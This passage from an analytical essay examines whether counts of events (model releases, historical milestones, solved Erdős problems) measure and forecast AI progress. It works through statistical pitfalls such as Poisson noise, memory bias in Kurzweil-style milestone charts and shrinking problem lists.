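Counting releases can introduce a milder form of circularity. Companies tend to hold back a new model until it is clearly better than the last, and they know its benchmark scores before they decide. This threshold would make progress per release look steady, so the steadiness would not be evidence that a company could progress faster by releasing more often.

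### Getting back to a date

Even when event counts track AI progress well, forecasting the date when AI will reach some level takes two estimates. The forecaster has to estimate how many more events it will take and then when that many will have occurred, which requires a forecast of N(t), the number of events by time t.

Mandelbrot made this objection to Clark's approach in 1973, in a comment that Easley and colleagues quote. He argued that if prices behave smoothly on a special clock, that clock must run at a random and highly variable speed, so finding it doesn't help economic prediction unless someone can predict its speed. Easley and colleagues agree that this was true for the traders of Mandelbrot's time, who made decisions by the day or the month, but reply that high-frequency traders don't need to convert back to calendar time. A trader who knows how much the price will vary over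 the next 50,000 contracts can profit from it whether those contracts take milliseconds or hours.

The reply works only for people who act on the event clock. In AI, for example, a team that tests each new model before release can plan around how much stronger the next one is likely to be without knowing which month it will arrive. But an investor paying for a data centre or a legislature writing a law needs to know the month. Angstmann and Gebbie make the same distinction in finance, where trading desks can use an event clock but managing risk over longer periods means reconciling it with the calendar.

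The cost of converting can be calculated. Suppose each release adds μ doublings on average, with a variance of σ² between releases, and that the number N of releases in a year is itself uncertain. If the size of the gains does not depend on the number of releases, the total gain has

variance = (average of N) · σ² + (variance of N) · μ²

For example, if a company releases five models a year, and each adds 0.6 doublings on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected gain is three doublings, or eightfold. If the company sticks to its schedule, the variance of the total gain is 5 × 0.09, the standard error is 0.67 doublings, and the 95% range runs from about threefold to 20-fold. If releases instead come at random moments, still averaging five a year, the variance of N is 5. The standard error more than doubles, to 1.5 doublings, and the range widens to between no growth and 64-fold.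 Real release schedules fall between these two cases. In the random case, four-fifths of the variance comes from the number of events, which the event clock leaves out.

If events come at a steady pace, N(t) is a straight line, and plotting progress against events instead of dates only relabels the axis. Event time can improve a forecast of dates only if the pace of events varies, progress per event stays constant, and the forecaster has some way to predict the pace, such as a company's published release plans.

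### Cumulative production as a clock

Economists have tested a different alternative to the calendar on many more technologies. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built had doubled. Wright's law generalizes this to other products:

cost = B · x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production, the number of units ever made, and B and w are constants. If w is 0.32, each doubling of x cuts the cost by about 20%. The clock here is x, and the usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. Researchers in this field use "Moore's law" for the rival hypothesis that the cost of any technology falls by a constant percentage each year, however many units people make.

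*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared these laws and four others on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It made forecasts from past dates, as Farmer and Lafond did. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind, though somewhat worse over long periods. A formula that used only each year's output, and so measured economies of scale, did worse over short periods. Another, which combined Wright's law with Moore's, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law.

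Wright's and Moore's laws gave such similar results because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production x doubles every D years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then the cost falls by 20% every D years, which is Moore's law. If D is three years, both laws predict a fall of about 7% a year, and no amount of such data could show whether the cause was the units produced or the years that passed. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* adds that when production grows at a constant rate, even the expected size of the forecast errors is the same for both laws. Wright's law can do better only if the growth of production has fluctuated a lot, and it rarely had in that study's 51 technologies.

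The laws give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose production starts doubling every year and a half instead of every three years. Over the next six years, production doubles four times, and Wright's law predicts a cost of 41% of today's. Moore's law, which extrapolates the old rate of cost decline, predicts 64%.

The Second World War provided this kind of break. American output of military goods first rose and then fell, so cumulative production and the calendar no longer moved together (INET Oxford, *INET Researcher Seminar*). In ordinary markets, low prices raise sales, so it is hard to tell whether production cut the cost or the lower cost increased production. Wartime purchases avoid this problem because the government decided how much to buy mostly for military reasons. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022)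 used a large collection of wartime data and found that experience and a general time trend each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs.

The cost of space launches also fell unevenly. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) covers 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025, during which the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 to $3,868. Costs fell quickly during the race to the Moon and then did not fall again until the early 1990s. Wright's law fits this record slightly better than Moore's law, with an R² of 0.79 against 0.74.

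Terzi and Nicoli's forecast has the same weakness as event time. Wright's law predicts cost from the amount of payload launched, so to attach years to the costs they had to assume how fast payload would grow. If it grows 13.3% a year, as it has since 2010, they expect a cost of about $300 a kilogram in 2040. Their most cautious projection of payload implies a 75% fall, to just under $1,000, so the same cost curve gives forecasts for 2040 that differ by a factor of about three. The tests of Wright's law against Moore's used the production that actually occurred, which a forecaster at the time would have had to guess. Wright's small lead in those tests therefore overstates its advantage for predicting dates.

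Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to cumulative production. Because computing power and METR's time horizons both grew steadily until 2025, a straight line fits horizons about equally well against compute and against the calendar, as with Wright's and Moore's laws. Only a change in the growth of computing power or horizons can separate the two explanations. The acceleration at Anthropic in 2026, which METR did not attribute to computing power, may be such a change. Plotted against raw computing power, the company's line would have bent upwards.

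## Counts of historical and AI events as measures of progress

The best-known chart that measures progress by events appears in *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It plots milestones from the history of life and technology, such as the first cells with nuclei, stone tools and the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, so milestones seem to come faster and faster.

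According to Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the rate of progress doubles every decade, so a century of progress at today's rate will take 25 years. That figure is correct only if progress runs at each decade's final rate throughout the decade. If the rate doubles smoothly, the same progress will take about 30 years.

### The dates behind the chart

One version of the chart uses dates collected by the physicist Theodore Modis. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he gathered 302 dates from 15 timelines and treated each of 28 clusters of dates as one milestone. He acknowledges that only 12 of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the rest came from a biology professor's class assignment.

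The table shows some of the milestones, counted back from the year 2000.

| Milestone | Years ago | Years until the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| Humans and chimpanzees diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 57% |
| Invention of agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 41% |
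| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| Radio, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The gap is about half the milestone's age throughout the list. The median is 51%, and all but one of the 26 gaps are between 34% and 75% of the milestone's age.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned the gaps into a rate, the number of milestones per year, and found that it closely follows

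rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. This curve is a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential, but an exponential never becomes infinite. Korotayev did not expect infinitely fast progress in 2029 either. He read the date as a turning point after which change would slow down.

The fit's R² of 0.999 is less impressive than it sounds. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out that large errors are hard to see on charts with two logarithmic axes, because doubling or halving a value hardly moves the point. The gaps on Modis's list range from six billion years down to 45 years, so even if each were typically wrong by a factor of two, a straight line would still have an R² of about 0.985. The date 2029 also depends on only the last few gaps, since moving the end point by 29 years changes the age of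 writing by less than 1%.

If the gap between milestones is half the age of the earlier one, a milestone two weeks old should have a successor within a week, which is a strange result. In September 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the previous month and wrote in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) that major inventions should now be arriving about once a week. Kurzweil replied that lines on such a chart cannot be extended, because a logarithmic axis of past time cannot show the future. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) repeated that the chart shows only that past changes accelerated. He accepted extending a trend on an ordinary time axis if nothing is about to stop the growth. The reply is mathematically reasonable, but it means the chart cannot be used as a forecast, although Kurzweil had titled it "Countdown to Singularity".

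### What chroniclers remember

Even the claim about the past is doubtful, because people know more about recent events than about old ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this objection to his own list of historical turning points in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. The list starts about 41,000 years ago, and each turning point is half as far from the year 2040 as the one before. He also warned readers that he was born in 1963 and would like to see the end of the series, which might have influenced his choices.

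He imagined a historian in 1525 doing the same. Printing with movable type reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, they add up to 96 years, and history converges in 1540. The Technology Liberation Front made a similar list for 1906, from the printing press through the steam engine, railway, telegraph and telephone to radio, and estimated that it converged around 1945. The gaps on that list are also typically a little over half of each invention's age.

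Forgetting alone can produce the line. Suppose that one important invention has appeared every ten years for 10,240 years, so the pace has never changed. A chronicler remembers only the inventions from 10, 20, 40, 80 years ago and so on, doubling each time.

| Age of a remembered invention | Years until the next remembered one | Inventions actually made in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 5,120 | 512 |
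| 2,560 | 1,280 | 128 |
| 640 | 320 | 32 |
| 160 | 80 | 8 |
| 40 | 20 | 2 |

The gap after each remembered event is always half the event's age, as it typically is on Modis's list, although the true gap is always ten years. The same happens on average if the chance of remembering an event is inversely proportional to its age, because the chronicler would then remember, on average, as many events from 100 to 200 years ago as from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago. Remembering two events per doubling instead of one would move the line down without changing its slope.

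Korotayev's strongest evidence for a real law is that a second list gave almost the same curve. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled it from entirely different sources, most of them Russian, and few of its events closely match Modis's. Its curve becomes infinite in 2027, and its constant is 1.9, compared with 2.1 for Modis's list. But Modis and Panov were both looking back from around 2000. If fading memory and evidence shape such lists, two people writing at about the same time should get similar curves even when they choose different events. Comparing lists from different centuries would be a better test, and the examples for 1525 and 1906 suggest that the date when the curve becomes infinite depends on when the compiler lived.

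Modis concedes that the fading of distant events "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". A list of remembered milestones would therefore look much the same whether or not history had accelerated. History may still have accelerated, and technological change is clearly faster than biological evolution, as Technology Liberation Front grants.

### Forecasting the next milestone

Modis used his milestones to make forecasts. He assumed that they were all equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is then a constant divided by the time until the next milestone, so his graph of change contains no information beyond the milestones' dates.

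An exponential fitted to these values predicted the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with one arriving every six days by 2022. An S-curve predicted them in 2033, 2078 and 2146. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that none of the milestones the exponential predicted for 2018 or earlier had appeared. This is fair evidence against the exponential, although Modis also decided what counted as a milestone.

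Modis has since changed his criteria. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) has a shorter list of 14 milestones that includes AI, dated to 2023, ten years before the S-curve's next milestone. It moves fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* from 555,000 to 300,000, which reverses their order. The date for AI matters more for the forecast. The Internet, dated to 1995, gets a change of 1/28 because 28 years separate it from AI, and Modis concludes that change is probably near its peak. Dating AI to 2012, when deep learning began its rise, would give 1/17 and make the latest jump in the rate of change 2.7-fold instead of 1.6-fold.

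### How much counts vary by chance

A list compiled as events happen avoids errors of memory, but its counts still fluctuate by chance. If events occur independently at a constant average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. When 16 events are expected in a year, the actual count will therefore often be as low as 12 or as high as 20.

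Suppose someone counts 9 AI breakthroughs in one year and 16 in the next. The difference is 7, and its standard error is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the rise is only 1.4 standard errors. If the rate had not changed, at least 16 of the 25 events would fall in the second year about 11% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.8 to 4, or from a slight decline to a quadrupling. The same proportional rise would be about 2 standard errors with counts of 19 and 34, and about 4.4 with counts of 90 and 160.

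These figures are too optimistic if events come in bursts, as AI results tend to, since one new system may solve several problems in a week. If events arrive in independent groups of four, the variance is four times as large, and the rise from 9 to 16 is only 0.7 standard errors.

The intervals between events show timing that yearly totals omit. Sixteen events spread evenly over a year and sixteen that come progressively closer together give the same count, but only the second pattern suggests a rising rate. Lemon (2014), in *The analysis of event rates using intervals*, simulated a series of events that occurred about twice a year, with intervals that grew from 130 days to more than 200. A test on yearly counts found no trend (p = 0.89, where a small p means that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a trend), but a test on the intervals found a clear one (p = 0.001). For the 65 hurricanes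 that struck Florida between 1900 and 1999, the counts gave p = 0.24 and the intervals gave p = 0.015, pointing to a slight slowdown.

The hurricane result needs some caution because hurricanes are seasonal. The intervals between them are mostly either a few weeks or most of a year or more, which doesn't fit the pattern the test assumes. AI releases may have a similar pattern. Single intervals between random events also vary widely, with a standard deviation as large as their average. With an average gap of 40 days, 22% of gaps are shorter than 10 days, so two launches in one week mean little.

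An analyst should also include the time since the most recent event. If events have come every 40 days on average and none has come for 120 days, the chance of so long a wait at the old rate is only 5%. This evidence is easy to miss in a list of breakthroughs, because the list records only events.

### Release cadence

Model releases are easier to count than breakthroughs, but a change in how often companies release them can distort even a chart plotted by date. Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases automatically look like faster progress.

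Suppose a laboratory's ability to build models rises steadily by 10 index points a year. It releases a model at the start of each of the first three years and then one every month. For each year, the table gives the average score of the best model available and the average when straight lines connect the scores of successive releases.

| Year | Best available model | Gain | Straight lines between releases | Gain |
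|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | | 105 | |
| 2 | 110.0 | 10.0 | 115 | 10 |
| 3 | 124.6 | 14.6 | 125 | 10 |
| 4 | 134.6 | 10.0 | 135 | 10 |

In year 3 the best model available to users seems to improve almost 50% faster, because monthly releases remove most of the delay between the laboratory and the public, which averaged half a year with yearly releases. Users do benefit, but this gain can happen only once and does not measure the pace of research.

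Epoch AI's correction works like the right-hand side of the table. It joined successive record-setting models with straight lines and read off a value for every day. It also measured forecast errors daily, so that months with many releases did not count for more than quiet ones. It repeated the analysis with three other versions of the data, which used each record-setting model at its release, the main numbered models of three companies, and the best score available each day. The conclusion that progress had sped up on three of four measures held in every version, so more frequent releases do not explain it. The correction works for past data, but the most recent weeks remain uncertain because the line from the latest model cannot be drawn until the next record-setting model appears.

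The half-joking essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) uses the intervals between AI model releases as part of its evidence for a coming singularity. Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five series: scores on MMLU, the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys, the intervals between releases of leading models, the share of code written with the assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers on "emergent" AI behaviour. For each series, he tested a range of dates, calculating how well the data fit a hyperbola that becomes infinite on each date. If a series curves towards infinity at a particular date, the fit should be best at that date and worse for later ones. If the series is straight, the fit keeps improving as the date moves later, because a hyperbola that becomes infinite in the distant future is almost a straight line over the period of the data.

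Only the count of papers gave a finite date, in 2034. A straight line fitted the shrinking intervals between releases better. Without the papers, the estimated date moved to the edge of the range he had searched. He concluded that people's excitement was accelerating while machines improved at a constant rate.

The contrast is less sharp than it appears. MMLU scores and Copilot's share of code cannot exceed 100%, so neither could grow without limit, and the Copilot series had only two points. Pedersen had also taken the logarithm of tokens per dollar, so a straight line in that series means exponential growth. The count of papers measures researchers' interest and vocabulary, and "emergent" may have become fashionable. Still, the exercise shows that a count of publications can easily accelerate without a matching change in what AI can do.

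### The first time an AI did something

Many lists of AI progress consist of firsts, such as the first AI to write a book or pass a particular exam. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* explains why these events mislead. A program called Racter wrote *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, which was published in 1984 and attracted interest only because a computer had written it. People have announced since the 1960s that computers passed the Turing test, mostly because the judges were unqualified. With such loose criteria, a first may be recorded decades before AI has the ability it is supposed to show.

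Whether an AI system achieves a first also depends on how many times people try. If a system has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, 20 attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success and 100 attempts give 63%. The same system can therefore achieve a first this year that it missed last year, just because more people used it. Second Thoughts suggests waiting for several results in different fields, and excluding any that people publish only because an AI produced them. This delays the milestone but makes it much less likely to be a fluke.

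### Erdős problems

The richest recent source of countable AI successes is a list of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest successes in mathematics as of August 2026 had come from this list. Published counts of these successes differ greatly.

Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 math problems into the "solved" column since October, or roughly 25 a month. Most of the help was in finding published solutions that other mathematicians had overlooked. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported the same total in February, out of 1,179 conjectures, and said ChatGPT had constructed an original and valid proof in at least two cases. The count for those months could therefore be about 100 or as few as two,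 depending on whether finding a published solution qualifies. A chart that mixed the two criteria would be useless for judging the pace of progress.

The counts also depend on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts, of which only 1–2% had succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, who confirmed a first autonomous solution dated 4 January 2026, warned that successes spread widely while failures rarely get published. If 1.5% of attempts succeed, increasing attempts from 200 one month to 1,000 the next would raise the count from three to fifteen with no change in the AI.

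In May, Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaProof Nexus had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, with the proof checker Lean verifying each step, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress*. The denominator makes it possible to estimate a success rate, but with only nine successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The nine results also came from one system in one study, so they are closer to a single event than to nine independent ones.

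Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) counted two significant solutions in the month before 29 May. Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, obtained one of them by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement. The difference between this count and the nine from DeepMind's list doesn't show that progress was slower in one place than the other, because the nine could include any problem on the list, while the two include only those that Physics World considered significant.

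### Lists that shrink and lists that grow

The number of problems AI solves each month from a fixed list can fall even while AI improves, because fewer problems remain. If AI solves 10% of the remaining problems on a list of 100 every month, it solves ten in the first month and only about three in the twelfth, although its ability has not changed. The decline is steeper in practice because AI solves the easy problems first.

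Second Thoughts, which looks for a test based on real work, describes a version of this problem that is harder to fix. The share of open requests on software projects that an AI can handle stops being a good measure once AI starts handling them, because the requests still open are then the ones AI cannot do. The score stays near zero however much AI improves. An alternative is the share of completed requests that AI completed without help. That share can rise as AI improves, but it reflects everyone's use of AI more than the ability of any one model.

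An open list of problems grows as it gets more attention. Activity on the Erdős website rose sharply after ChatGPT began finding old solutions, and some problems had counted as open only because nobody had searched hard enough for an answer. Mathematicians can also add new questions at any time, and companies can try their systems on collections that nobody had tried before. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences and solved nine Erdős problems. Adding the 44 to a running total of "open problems solved by AI" would multiply that month's count by almost six without showing that the system had become better at either kind of problem.

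### When a count is informative

A count can measure progress if someone sets the list of targets before the attempts start, keeps the same criteria for success and gives every system the same resources. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark built this way. It has 68 significant problems that were open in August 2026, each written in Lean, and AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. At $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none.

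The 3% score represents two of the 68 problems, too few to show a rate of progress yet. The list is also harder than those behind the earlier counts, because its problems had remained unsolved after months of attempts by people using AI. A lower score on it would therefore not mean that AI had got worse. To compare scores over time, researchers need to test old and new models on the same 68 problems, and to start a second list before nearly all of the first is solved, testing some models on both.

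Counting solved problems equally is reasonable only if they are of similar importance. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 would add one to the tally, the same as the proof of a minor conjecture. Weights can correct this, but they make the total noisier. If independent random events have weights w, the variance of their total is roughly the sum of w². A year with nine minor results of weight 1 and one major result of weight 20 has a total of 29, with a standard error of about 20. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the major result, so one such year is a poor guide to the next.

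The weights also have to be set before anyone knows which problems will be solved, because someone who sets them afterwards can make the same year look like a breakthrough or a disappointment. Second Thoughts describes how people repeatedly decide, after a program passes a test, that the test never required intelligence.
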